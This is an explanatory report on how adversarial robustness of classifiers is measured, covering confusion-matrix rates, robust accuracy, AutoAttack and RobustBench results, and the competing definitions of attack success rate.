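# Attack success rate, robust accuracy and true and false positive rates: how robustness is measured for classifiers with two or more classes

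## Classifiers, attacks and the four counts of a confusion matrix

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as files into malicious and benign, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps sorting correctly when someone deliberately alters the inputs to make it err. Researchers report robustness as a few rates, chiefly robust accuracy (the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every alteration the attacker is allowed to make), attack success rate, and true and false positive rates. All of these are fractions calculated from counts of right and wrong predictions, so this section starts with the counts.

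The correct class of an input is its label. Developers usually train a classifier on labelled inputs, then test it on other labelled inputs not used in training. Most classifiers compute a score before they give an answer. With two classes, a single score is enough. For example, a malware filter might give each file a score between 0 and 1 and flag every file whose score reaches a decision threshold, such as 0.5. The filter's operator can change the threshold without retraining the classifier, and lowering it flags more files, some rightly and some wrongly. With more than two classes, the classifier typically computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

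### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a test input that someone has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it. This is roughly the definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Modifying inputs in this way is called an evasion attack. An evasion attacker changes only the inputs to a finished classifier, whereas a poisoning attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Researchers demonstrated evasion against simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to evade neural networks.

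In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, change its label for a photograph of a panda from "panda" to "gibbon". Their paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), describes how they shifted every pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints both with GoogLeNet's labels.

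The method takes one step. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its score for the correct label falls. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the true label)

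Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. If the score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Goodfellow and his co-authors also tried the attack on a simple two-class problem, telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Their classifier got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits.

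Attackers in practice often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, apparently without computing gradients. Attackers who alter malware face a further constraint because the program must still run.

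An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Any targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, but an attacker who wanted "school bus" fails if the classifier labels a panda "gibbon". The gradient method works for both kinds of attack. To reach a chosen label t, the attacker computes the loss for t and steps in a direction that lowers it. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

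In this report, "targeted" always refers to the label, but the literature also uses the word in other ways. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) calls an attack targeted when it aims at a specific algorithm or architecture, and uses "error-specific" and "error-generic" for the distinction about labels. It also cites an older taxonomy in which a targeted attack is aimed at a particular input.

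Even with only two labels, an attacker can want either kind of mistake. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a network intrusion detector. One attacker wants to slip past it unnoticed, while another wants it to raise so many alarms over legitimate traffic that the staff stop reading them or the service stops working. A single error figure combines both kinds of mistake, which is the main reason for counting them separately.

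### The four counts and the rates that come from them

Counting them separately requires a decision about which class is positive. The positive class is the one that the classifier is meant to detect, and for a malware filter that is malware. Each tested file then falls into one of four cells, which together form a confusion matrix. Take a filter that has examined 1,000 files, 100 of them malicious, before any attack:

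| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Benign | 18 false positives (FP) | 882 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow.

- Accuracy is the share of all files that the filter gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) = 977 / 1,000 = 97.7%.
- The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of malicious files that it flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 95 / 100 = 95%.
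- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 18 / 900 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious: TP / (TP + FP) = 95 / 113, about 84%.

FPR and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 18 false positives. Those 18 files are 2% of the 900 benign files but 16% of the 113 alerts, and the analyst who has to open the alerts will notice the 16%.

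Every rate except accuracy depends on which class is positive. If benign files were the positive class, the same filter would have a TPR of 882 / 900 = 98%, an FPR of 5 / 100 = 5% and a precision of 882 / 887, or 99.4%. A TPR is therefore hard to interpret unless the positive class is also stated.

A rate's name is also a less reliable guide than its formula. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use "false alarm rate" for FP / (FP + TN), as most writers do. *A Hybrid Approach For Malware Classification Using Secondary Features Fusion* (2026) also takes malware as the positive class, but describes its false alarm rate as the proportion of malware programs incorrectly identified. Read literally, that is instead the share of malware missed. The same paper counts a true positive when the classifier correctly identifies malware "and their families", so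 it is unclear how to count a file that the classifier flags as malware but assigns to the wrong family.

TPR and FPR also depend on the threshold, and they move together. Baygin and colleagues built a synthetic test set of 2,000 cases, a tenth of them positive, and applied several thresholds to one fixed set of scores. At 0.5 the TPR was 82% and the FPR 6%. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 raised the TPR to 95%, but the FPR went up to about 19%. Raising it to 0.568 brought the FPR under 4% and the TPR down to 78%. So a high TPR on its own is cheap: a filter that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. (A plot of TPR against FPR over all thresholds is the ROC curve.)

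### Why accuracy moves with the class sizes

Accuracy is a weighted mean of how well the classifier does on each class, and the weights are the class sizes. Let n be the number of test inputs and p the share of them that are positive. There are then p × n positives, and the classifier gets a fraction TPR of them right, so TP = p × n × TPR. There are (1 − p) × n negatives. The classifier wrongly flags a fraction FPR of these and gets the rest right, so TN = (1 − p) × n × (1 − FPR). Adding the two and dividing by n gives

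accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR).

For the malware filter this is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.977, as before.

The share p appears in the formula for accuracy, but it cancels out of TPR and FPR, because each of those looks at one class only. If a tester doubles the number of benign files and the new ones resemble the old, FP and TN both double and their ratio stays put. Precision mixes the two classes and does depend on p. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, write it as

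precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

which tends to zero as positives become rare, unless the FPR is extremely small.

By comparison, a filter that flags nothing gets all 900 benign files right and all 100 malicious ones wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, or 1 − p in general, where p is the share of malware. Its TPR and FPR are both zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no alerts to divide by. If we keep the real filter's TPR at 95% and its FPR at 2% and change only the share of malware, we get the following results:

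| Share of malicious files | Accuracy, malware filter | Accuracy, flagging nothing | Precision, malware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | 50% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 90% | 84.1% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 99% | 32.4% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 4.5% |

The filter's accuracy barely changes with the malware share, because it must lie between the filter's accuracies on the two classes, 95% and 98%. The accuracy of a do-nothing filter, which flags no files, rises as malware becomes rarer. The do-nothing filter classifies TN + FP files correctly and the real one classifies TP + TN correctly, so the real filter is more accurate only if TP is larger than FP, which is the same as a precision above one half. For this filter, that happens when malware makes up more than about 2.1% of the files.

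Some real detectors are less accurate than a rule that flags nothing. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, tested six standard models on DS2OS, a public set of traffic records from connected devices, which they used as a stand-in for data on hijacked cloud machines. The test portion held 104,381 normal records and 3,005 attacks. Four of the models, all built from decision trees, reached an accuracy of 96.26%, with a TPR of 96.6% and an FPR of 3.8%. Their precision was 42.6%, so most of their alerts were false. Flagging nothing would have given an accuracy of 97.2%. This difference is a poor reason to reject the models, since they found nearly all the attacks. Training can also produce a model that flags nothing. In preliminary runs, before synthetic attack records were added to the training data, training produced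 models that predicted only the majority class.

Another of their models, which labels a record using the five most similar records in the training data, had an accuracy of 99.21%, compared with 97.2% for the do-nothing rule. Its alerts were almost always right, but it missed more than a quarter of the attacks, so beating the do-nothing rule gives little assurance that a model catches most attacks.

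Differences in the share of attacks also distort comparisons of accuracy between test sets. Chakravorty and Elsayed ran the same six models on NSL-KDD, an older collection of network connections whose official test set includes kinds of attack absent from the training data. The best of them, a tree-based model called XGBoost, had an accuracy of 80.47% there, against 96.26% on DS2OS. It was worse at finding attacks on NSL-KDD, with a TPR of 67.9%, though its FPR of 2.9% was slightly better. The accuracy formula can also be solved for p, given accuracy, TPR and FPR, and Baygin and colleagues use this to check whether published figures are consistent. Here it gives an attack share of about 57%, compared with 2.8% on DS2OS. With the DS2OS share, the same TPR and FPR would have produced an accuracy of 96.3%, almost the same as on DS2OS, even though the model missed 32% of attacks on NSL-KDD and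 only 3% on DS2OS.

The 10% share in the malware example is realistic. *Uncertainty-Driven Hierarchical Sampling for Unbalanced Continual Malware Detection with Time-Series Update-Based Retrieval* (2025) reports a ratio of benign to malicious files in Android malware detection close to nine to one, and therefore uses the unweighted mean of TPR and 1 − FPR instead of plain accuracy. A simple neural network in its experiments averaged a TPR of 76.23% and an FPR of 0.52%. At exactly nine to one, these rates give an accuracy of 97.2%. The malware filter above has an accuracy of 97.7%, only half a percentage point higher, but the neural network lets through nearly five times as much malware.

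TPR and FPR do not depend on class sizes as long as the kinds of positives and negatives stay fixed. In practice, when the share of positives changes, the kind of positives often changes too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models this for medical tests. As a disease becomes rarer in the modelled population, the same test with the same threshold catches a smaller share of the sick and clears a larger share of the healthy, with both rates varying by as much as 30%. A malware filter would probably behave similarly if its test files moved from well-known families to obscure ones. An attacker who rewrites malicious files changes the positives on purpose, and the TPR can then collapse even though p stays the same.

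### More than two classes

With k classes, the confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The entry in row "panda", column "gibbon" is the number of pandas that the classifier classified as gibbons. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of inputs. A successful untargeted attack moves an input from the diagonal to any other cell in its row, while a targeted attack has to move it to the target class's column. Some papers, including *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), use rows for predictions instead, so it is worth checking the orientation of a published matrix before reading it.

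## Robust accuracy: correct under every allowed alteration

Accuracy, TPR and FPR describe how a classifier does on a fixed list of inputs. Once an attacker is involved, each test input stands for all the altered versions that the attacker could submit in its place. Robust accuracy judges each input by the worst of these versions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, define it as the fraction of test points for which the classifier predicts the correct class under every alteration in a perturbation set, written Δ. For n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ and a classifier f,

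robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of inputs i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ).

An input counts as an error if even one allowed δ makes the classifier mislabel it. If 999,999 of a million alterations leave a panda labelled "panda" and one produces "gibbon", the panda is still an error. For ordinary image damage, such as JPEG compression, Croce and colleagues instead average the accuracy over types and severities of damage, because nobody is choosing the damage to cause a mistake.

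Two perturbation sets are standard for images. The ℓ∞ set lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most a budget ε. The ℓ2 set limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a large change to a few pixels or a small one to many. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

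Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, and the definition makes little sense otherwise. With an ℓ∞ budget of 128/255, an attacker could turn every picture into the same flat grey. In a ten-class problem, a deterministic classifier would then be right on at most one class, however good it was.

Robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy, because leaving the input alone is one of the allowed alterations. It also never rises as the budget grows, because a larger budget only adds alterations.

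### Attacks give an upper bound and proofs a lower one

There are too many allowed alterations to test them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. At a budget of 8/255, each value in an 8-bit image can take up to 17 levels, so one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Some exact methods avoid testing every version, but they do not scale to large networks. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for neural networks with a single layer, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

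Testers therefore run attacks. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors in many small steps and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. PGD-50, for example, takes 50 steps. Finding an allowed version that the classifier gets wrong proves that the input is not robust, but the attack can miss such a version even when one exists. The inputs still classified correctly after the attack therefore include all the robust ones and possibly some others, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

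The share of inputs that a certified method proves robust is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One kind of certified method calculates, for each class, a range that must contain the score under every alteration in Δ. If the range for the correct class lies entirely above the range for every other class, no allowed alteration can change the label. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the method fails to certify some robust inputs.

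Suppose a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack. PGD finds allowed alterations that cause errors on 330 of them, leaving 520, and a certified method proves that no allowed alteration causes an error on 410 of those. The robust accuracy is then between 41% and 52%. The other 110 images, which PGD failed to break and the certified method failed to certify, may or may not be robust.

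The gap between the lower and upper bounds can be much smaller. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, the public benchmark that Croce and colleagues run, includes a five-layer network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Of the 10,000 test images, 40 withstood the attack but were not proven robust. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, while many other entries exceed 85%. For networks trained without certification, the lower bound is often far too low, so Croce and colleagues rank models by upper bounds only.

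An upper bound on robust accuracy can be much too high if the attack used to measure it is weak. Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes learn to resist only those attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained networks this way at a budget of 8/255. The networks' clean accuracy was 84.89%, and a strong set of attacks reduced it to 0.00%.

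### Accuracy under one attack, and how it changes with the budget

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, wrote down the quantity that most papers of the time reported. Let A(x) be the altered input that an attack A produces from x within the budget ε. Then

accuracy under attack = (1/N) × (number of inputs i with C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ),

where C is the classifier and N the number of test inputs. The formula checks one alteration per input, whereas the definition of robust accuracy requires all of them. How much the choice of attack matters is clear from their results for four defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, all at 8/255:

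| Attack | PGD-AT | TRADES | ADP | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 56.0% | 60.9% | 56.0% | 29.0% |
| BIM (many small gradient steps) | 48.3% | 56.8% | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| NES (estimates gradients from output scores) | 65.5% | 66.7% | 12.1% | 79.7% |
| NATTACK (searches using output scores) | 48.6% | 55.8% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

PGD-AT is a network trained on images altered by PGD, and TRADES is a variant that balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy. ADP combines several networks trained to differ in their predictions. RSE adds random noise and averages the answers. Under FGSM, ADP looks as good as PGD-AT, but BIM causes it to misclassify most of the images it still gets right under FGSM. Under NES, RSE looks like the best defence in the table by a wide margin. Dong and colleagues think its random answers made the estimated gradients useless, which hinders NES but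 not BIM. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest one in each column is the most informative.

They recommended plotting two curves instead of reporting single figures. The first shows accuracy against the perturbation budget. To draw it, the tester finds the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image, by binary search if necessary. The accuracy at any budget ε is then the share of images that need more than ε. The second curve shows accuracy against attack strength, measured in steps or queries to the model. If one defence's accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, both have a robust accuracy of zero, but the second defence takes more work to break. A strength curve that is still falling at its right-hand end is also a sign that the attack stopped too early to give a good bound.

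The budget curves of two defences can cross, so the defence that is more accurate at one budget may be less accurate at another. In the white-box tests, where the attacker knows the whole model, TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Both budgets are well above the customary 8/255, so the crossing doesn't change the ranking there, but it does weaken the claim that TRADES is more robust in general.

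Mehouachi and Jabari compared plain one-step training with N-FGSM, which adds random noise to the images first. Plain training had the higher robust accuracy at budgets of 2/255 (74.72% to 73.14%) and 4/255 (61.58% to 59.81%), but at 8/255 it had zero, while N-FGSM had 41.65%. They trained separate networks for each budget, so these results compare training methods and don't show how one network's accuracy changes with the budget. Still, someone who had tested only at 4/255 would have picked the method that fails at 8/255.

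Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose a single number, the adversarial hypervolume, that covers a range of budgets. For each size of alteration, they take the smallest margin an attacker can force, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and count it as zero if the classifier errs. The adversarial hypervolume is the sum of these margins over all sizes from zero to ε. It can distinguish between weak defences whose accuracies at the full budget are all close to zero. But two quite different curves can enclose the same area, so the number doesn't show whether two classifiers' curves cross. It also depends on the classifier's scores, so two classifiers that label every altered image identically can get different values.

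### Combining several attacks

To fit the definition, an evaluation with several attacks should count an input as correct only if every attack fails on it. The resulting accuracy can't be calculated from the accuracies under each attack alone. Suppose two attacks each leave 60% of the inputs correct. The combined accuracy is 60% if both attacks break the same 40% of inputs, but it can be as low as 20% if they break entirely different inputs, because together they then break 80%.

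The 20% assumes that the classifier made no mistakes before the attack. Any inputs it already got wrong count as broken for both attacks, so the two sets of broken inputs must overlap. In general, if the attacks leave fractions a and b correct and the clean accuracy is c, the fraction correct under both attacks lies between a + b − c (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. At a clean accuracy of 90%, the two attacks in the example would together leave at least 30% correct.

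In practice, good attacks tend to break mostly the same inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports this input-by-input figure as "ensemble accuracy". For one network with a clean accuracy of 86.10%, the two strongest single attacks left 51.75% and 51.78% of inputs correctly classified. By the formula, those two alone could have left as little as 17.4%. The ensemble accuracy was 50.38%, 1.4 points below the accuracy under the stronger attack.

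Averaging accuracy over attacks gives a different figure from the input-by-input one. Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy have a mean of 60% regardless of how many inputs they both defeat, and adding a weak third attack that leaves 90% raises the mean to 70%. Adding an attack can only lower the input-by-input figure or leave it unchanged. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini criticised DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for reporting average performance over attacks, because an attacker would use whichever attack works.

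Averages are still used to compare many models with little compute. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities. They measured adversarial robustness as the geometric mean of the accuracies under FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy. Dividing by clean accuracy brings the measure closer to an attack success rate, which usually leaves out inputs the model misclassified before the attack. They report very similar conclusions with a stronger set of attacks, so the shortcut may do little harm when comparing a large and varied group of models, but it could seriously distort a judgement about one model. For ADP in the table above, the geometric mean of the FGSM and BIM figures is 26.1%, although BIM alone shows that the robust accuracy is at most 12.2%.

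### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard combination for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on the gap between class scores, which stays the same if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. (Such a multiplication changes no label, but it can make the gradients of the ordinary loss too small to use.)
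3. A targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that produces a given wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the inputs where all earlier attacks failed. This saves time and produces the input-by-input figure directly. Testers have no settings to tune, so they can't accidentally weaken an attack by choosing poor ones.

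AutoAttack often gives a much lower robust accuracy than PGD alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari's training method scored 51.31% under PGD-50 with ten random restarts and 42.43% under AutoAttack. They attribute the drop to AutoAttack's mix of complementary attacks. However, the two results probably come from different networks, since the clean accuracies reported with them also differ, at 81.67% and 79.81% respectively. This may explain part of the drop.

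The two PGD variants cause most of the errors. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that FAB and Square Attack caused no further errors on its models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to affect the results for the models it tests. Square Attack can cause further errors on networks with misleading gradients. On one such network, it lowered accuracy by more than ten points, to 18.50%, after the gradient-based attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues took this as a warning sign, since an attack that uses less information about the model should not do better. They reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

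RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models independently of their developers. It excludes three kinds of classifier that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust: those whose gradients are zero (for example because they round their inputs), those that give random answers, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Testing these properly requires an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. Some defences that meet the rules also need one, so each leaderboard has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation.

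In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, still lists it first. This entry misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under changes of at most 8/255. An undefended network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top RobustBench entry had a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

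The second-placed entry on both leaderboards uses MeanSparse, an operator that developers add to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. RobustBench lists three networks with MeanSparse on these two leaderboards, along with the networks they came from:

| Original network | Best known, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Best known, with MeanSparse |
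|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to help in all three cases. The last column comes from an adaptive attack that replaces the operator's true gradient with a more useful approximation, and under this attack the apparent gain disappears in all three. Which model ranks first therefore depends on the column used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack accuracy and calls the MeanSparse network, at 75.28%, the most robust. The mean over all 98 is 53.44%.

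### Rankings that change with the attack

The ranking of two defences can also change when the budget stays the same and only the attack changes. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-100 with several methods, including TRADES and BAT, a method meant to even out robustness between classes. Under PGD-100, BAT had the higher robust accuracy, at 28.71% compared with 27.89% for TRADES. TRADES did better under CW-30, a 30-step attack that uses a different loss, with 25.05% compared with 24.32% for BAT.

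Both results can be correct because all four numbers are upper bounds. BAT's robust accuracy is at most 24.32%, so at least 4.39 points of its PGD-100 score came from breakable images that PGD-100 failed to break. For TRADES the figure is 2.84 points. BAT's lead under PGD-100 is therefore due at least as much to the attack being weaker against BAT as to BAT being a stronger defence. TRADES is also ahead under AutoAttack. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, BAT's accuracy fell from 41.55% under PGD-100 to 24.59% under AutoAttack, while the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training fell from 53.18% to 47.27%.

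Robust accuracy varies less between strong attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* compares its own training method with two others, NuAT and LIET, under AutoAttack and a second strong set of attacks. The methods ranked in the same order both times, and each score changed by less than 0.1 points. The methods were only about half a point apart, so a small difference between the two sets of results could have changed the order.

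Agreement between attacks does not prove which model is more robust, because an untried attack might rank the models differently. Proving that one classifier is more robust than another on a given test set and budget requires a certified lower bound on the first one's robust accuracy that exceeds an upper bound on the second's. The five-layer network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard meets this condition against the entry directly below it, since its robust accuracy is at least 32.24% and the other's is at most 29.35%. On unaltered images, however, the five-layer network's accuracy is only 44.73%, compared with 92.80% for the other entry.

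## Attack success rate: which attempts are counted, and out of how many

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It comes from the same experiment as accuracy under attack, and the two add up to 100% if the classifier made no mistakes before the attack. Otherwise, the tester has to decide whether inputs that were already misclassified count as successes, count as failures or are left out, and the choice varies between papers and software libraries.

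Suppose a tester runs an untargeted attack on 100 inputs to a classifier with several classes, and records each input's label before and after:

| | Right after | Same wrong label after | New wrong label after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 48 | – | 32 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 3 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 51 | 10 | 39 | 100 |

The clean accuracy is 80% and the accuracy under attack is 51%. The attack caused 32 errors, corrected 3 and replaced one wrong label with another 7 times.

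### Four formulas for untargeted attacks

At least four formulas are in use, and each gives a different rate for this attack. The last two columns show what each formula would give for an attack that does nothing and for one that leaves every input misclassified.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate | Attack does nothing | Every input ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after | Inputs right before | 40% | 0% | 100% |
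| Right before, wrong after | All inputs | 32% | 0% | 80% |
| Wrong after | All inputs | 49% | 20% | 100% |
| Any change of label | All inputs | 42% | 0% | 80% to 100% |

Dong and colleagues divide the errors that the attack caused by the number of inputs that were right before it. If C is the classifier, A the attack and yᵢ the correct label of input xᵢ, then

ASR = (number of inputs i with C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ) / (number of inputs i with C(xᵢ) = yᵢ).

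In the example, this is 32/80, or 40%. From here on, ASR means this rate unless stated otherwise. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to keep the classifier's ordinary mistakes out of a measure of the attack. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) calls the same ratio the "fooling rate". In its simulations, four metal reflectors placed on and around a vehicle reached a fooling rate of 69.1% against one network that classifies radar images.

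Dividing the same 32 errors by all 100 inputs gives 32%. Jin and Chen (2024) call this the "adversarial-impact rate" in *TA3*, a system for testing decision trees against attacks that change single pixels. This rate equals clean accuracy × ASR, so it cannot exceed clean accuracy. Its complement, which they call the "attack-failure rate", is 68% in the example and includes the 20 inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

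Counting every error after the attack gives 49%. *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification*, from the Python robustness-testing library SecML-Torch, computes the rate this way, as 1 − accuracy on the attacked inputs. The result includes errors the classifier would have made without the attack. ALP, an ImageNet classifier that Dong and colleagues tested, had a clean accuracy of 49.0%, so an attack that changed nothing would have had a success rate of 51% against it.

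It isn't always clear which of these rates a paper means. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of successfully perturbed images by the total number of images, and describes the result as carrying the same information as robust accuracy. That is right if every misclassified image counts as successfully perturbed, because the rate is then 1 − robust accuracy. If the count includes only images that were classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, the rate is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so a reader also needs the clean accuracy to work out the robust accuracy.

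The 42% counts every change of label, including the 3 corrections. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives the formula for this rate as the share of inputs with f(A(x)) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier. It also uses "fooling rate" for attacks that aim to change the label when it describes universal perturbations, in which the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every image. The name "fooling rate" is therefore no more reliable than "attack success rate".

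Testers who count label changes don't need to know the correct labels. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, counted the changes caused by scanner noise, rather than by an attacker, in a classifier that identifies which part of the body a CT image shows. They scanned a human-sized dummy 150 times at each of four positions. At the lowest dose, where noise is strongest, the label changed in 57.3% of the chest scans and in none of the scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They also arranged the results in a confusion matrix with the noise-free prediction in place of the true class, so that every off-diagonal entry counts label changes.

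Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to theory, where an adversarial example has three definitions. The classifier's label for the altered input must differ from its label for the original input, from the correct label of the original input, or from the correct label of the altered input. Suppose an attacker draws over a handwritten 3 until it is an 8, and the classifier changes its answer from 3 to 8. The attack succeeds under the first two definitions but not under the third, because the classifier is right about the new image. The three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the alterations are small. Similarly, if the clean accuracy is 100%, all four rates in the table equal 1 − accuracy under attack.

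Attack success rate can also count either inputs or tries. If an attacker tries ten alterations on every input and three of the ten work each time, 30% of the tries succeed, but the attack succeeds on 100% of the inputs. Peng and colleagues' 57.3% is a share of tries, since all 150 chest scans show the same slice of the same dummy. Jin and Chen recommend printing both numbers beside the rate, for example "1000 objects, 10 attacks". When SecML-Torch combines several attacks, it counts inputs, and records an untargeted success if at least one of the attacks left the input misclassified.

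### Why two confusion matrices are not enough

A tester can't calculate the 40% from two confusion matrices, one made before the attack and one after. The matrices show that the classifier got 80 inputs right before the attack and 51 after it. The difference, 29, is the number of errors the attack caused minus the number it corrected. The attack could have corrected anywhere from 0 to all 20 of the original errors, so it caused between 29 and 49 new ones. The ASR could therefore be anywhere from 36.25% (29/80) to 61.25% (49/80).

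Separate rows for each class can at best narrow this range, because each row gives the same kind of difference for one class and still doesn't show which individual inputs changed. Of the four rates, only the 49% needs no pairing, because it uses only the results after the attack.

Jin and Chen's notation for paired results with two classes gives each input three letters: its true class, its label before the attack and its label after it. PPN, for example, is a positive that the classifier detected before the attack and missed afterwards. The confusion matrix from before the attack uses only the first two letters, so it counts PPN and PPP together as true positives. The matrix from after the attack uses only the first and third letters, so it counts PPN together with PNN, a positive that the classifier missed both times, as false negatives. All three letters are needed to separate the errors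 caused by the attack from those that were there already.

For some attacks, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had the altered images but not the paired originals, so it estimated the ASR from the drop in accuracy between a similar set of unaltered images and the altered ones. It checked this method on 36 models and 19 attacks for which both versions of each image were available. The estimates were too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points, because every error that an attack corrects makes the drop in accuracy smaller. In the example above, the same method would give an estimate of 36.25%, which is 3.75 points too low.

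That is a modest bias for a single result, but it could easily reverse the order of two models a point or two apart.

### From attack success rate to robust accuracy

The ASR and the accuracy under attack are linked by an identity. Of the inputs that were right before, a share of 1 − ASR stays right. The only other inputs that are right after the attack are those that it corrected. Therefore

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) + share of all inputs corrected by the attack.

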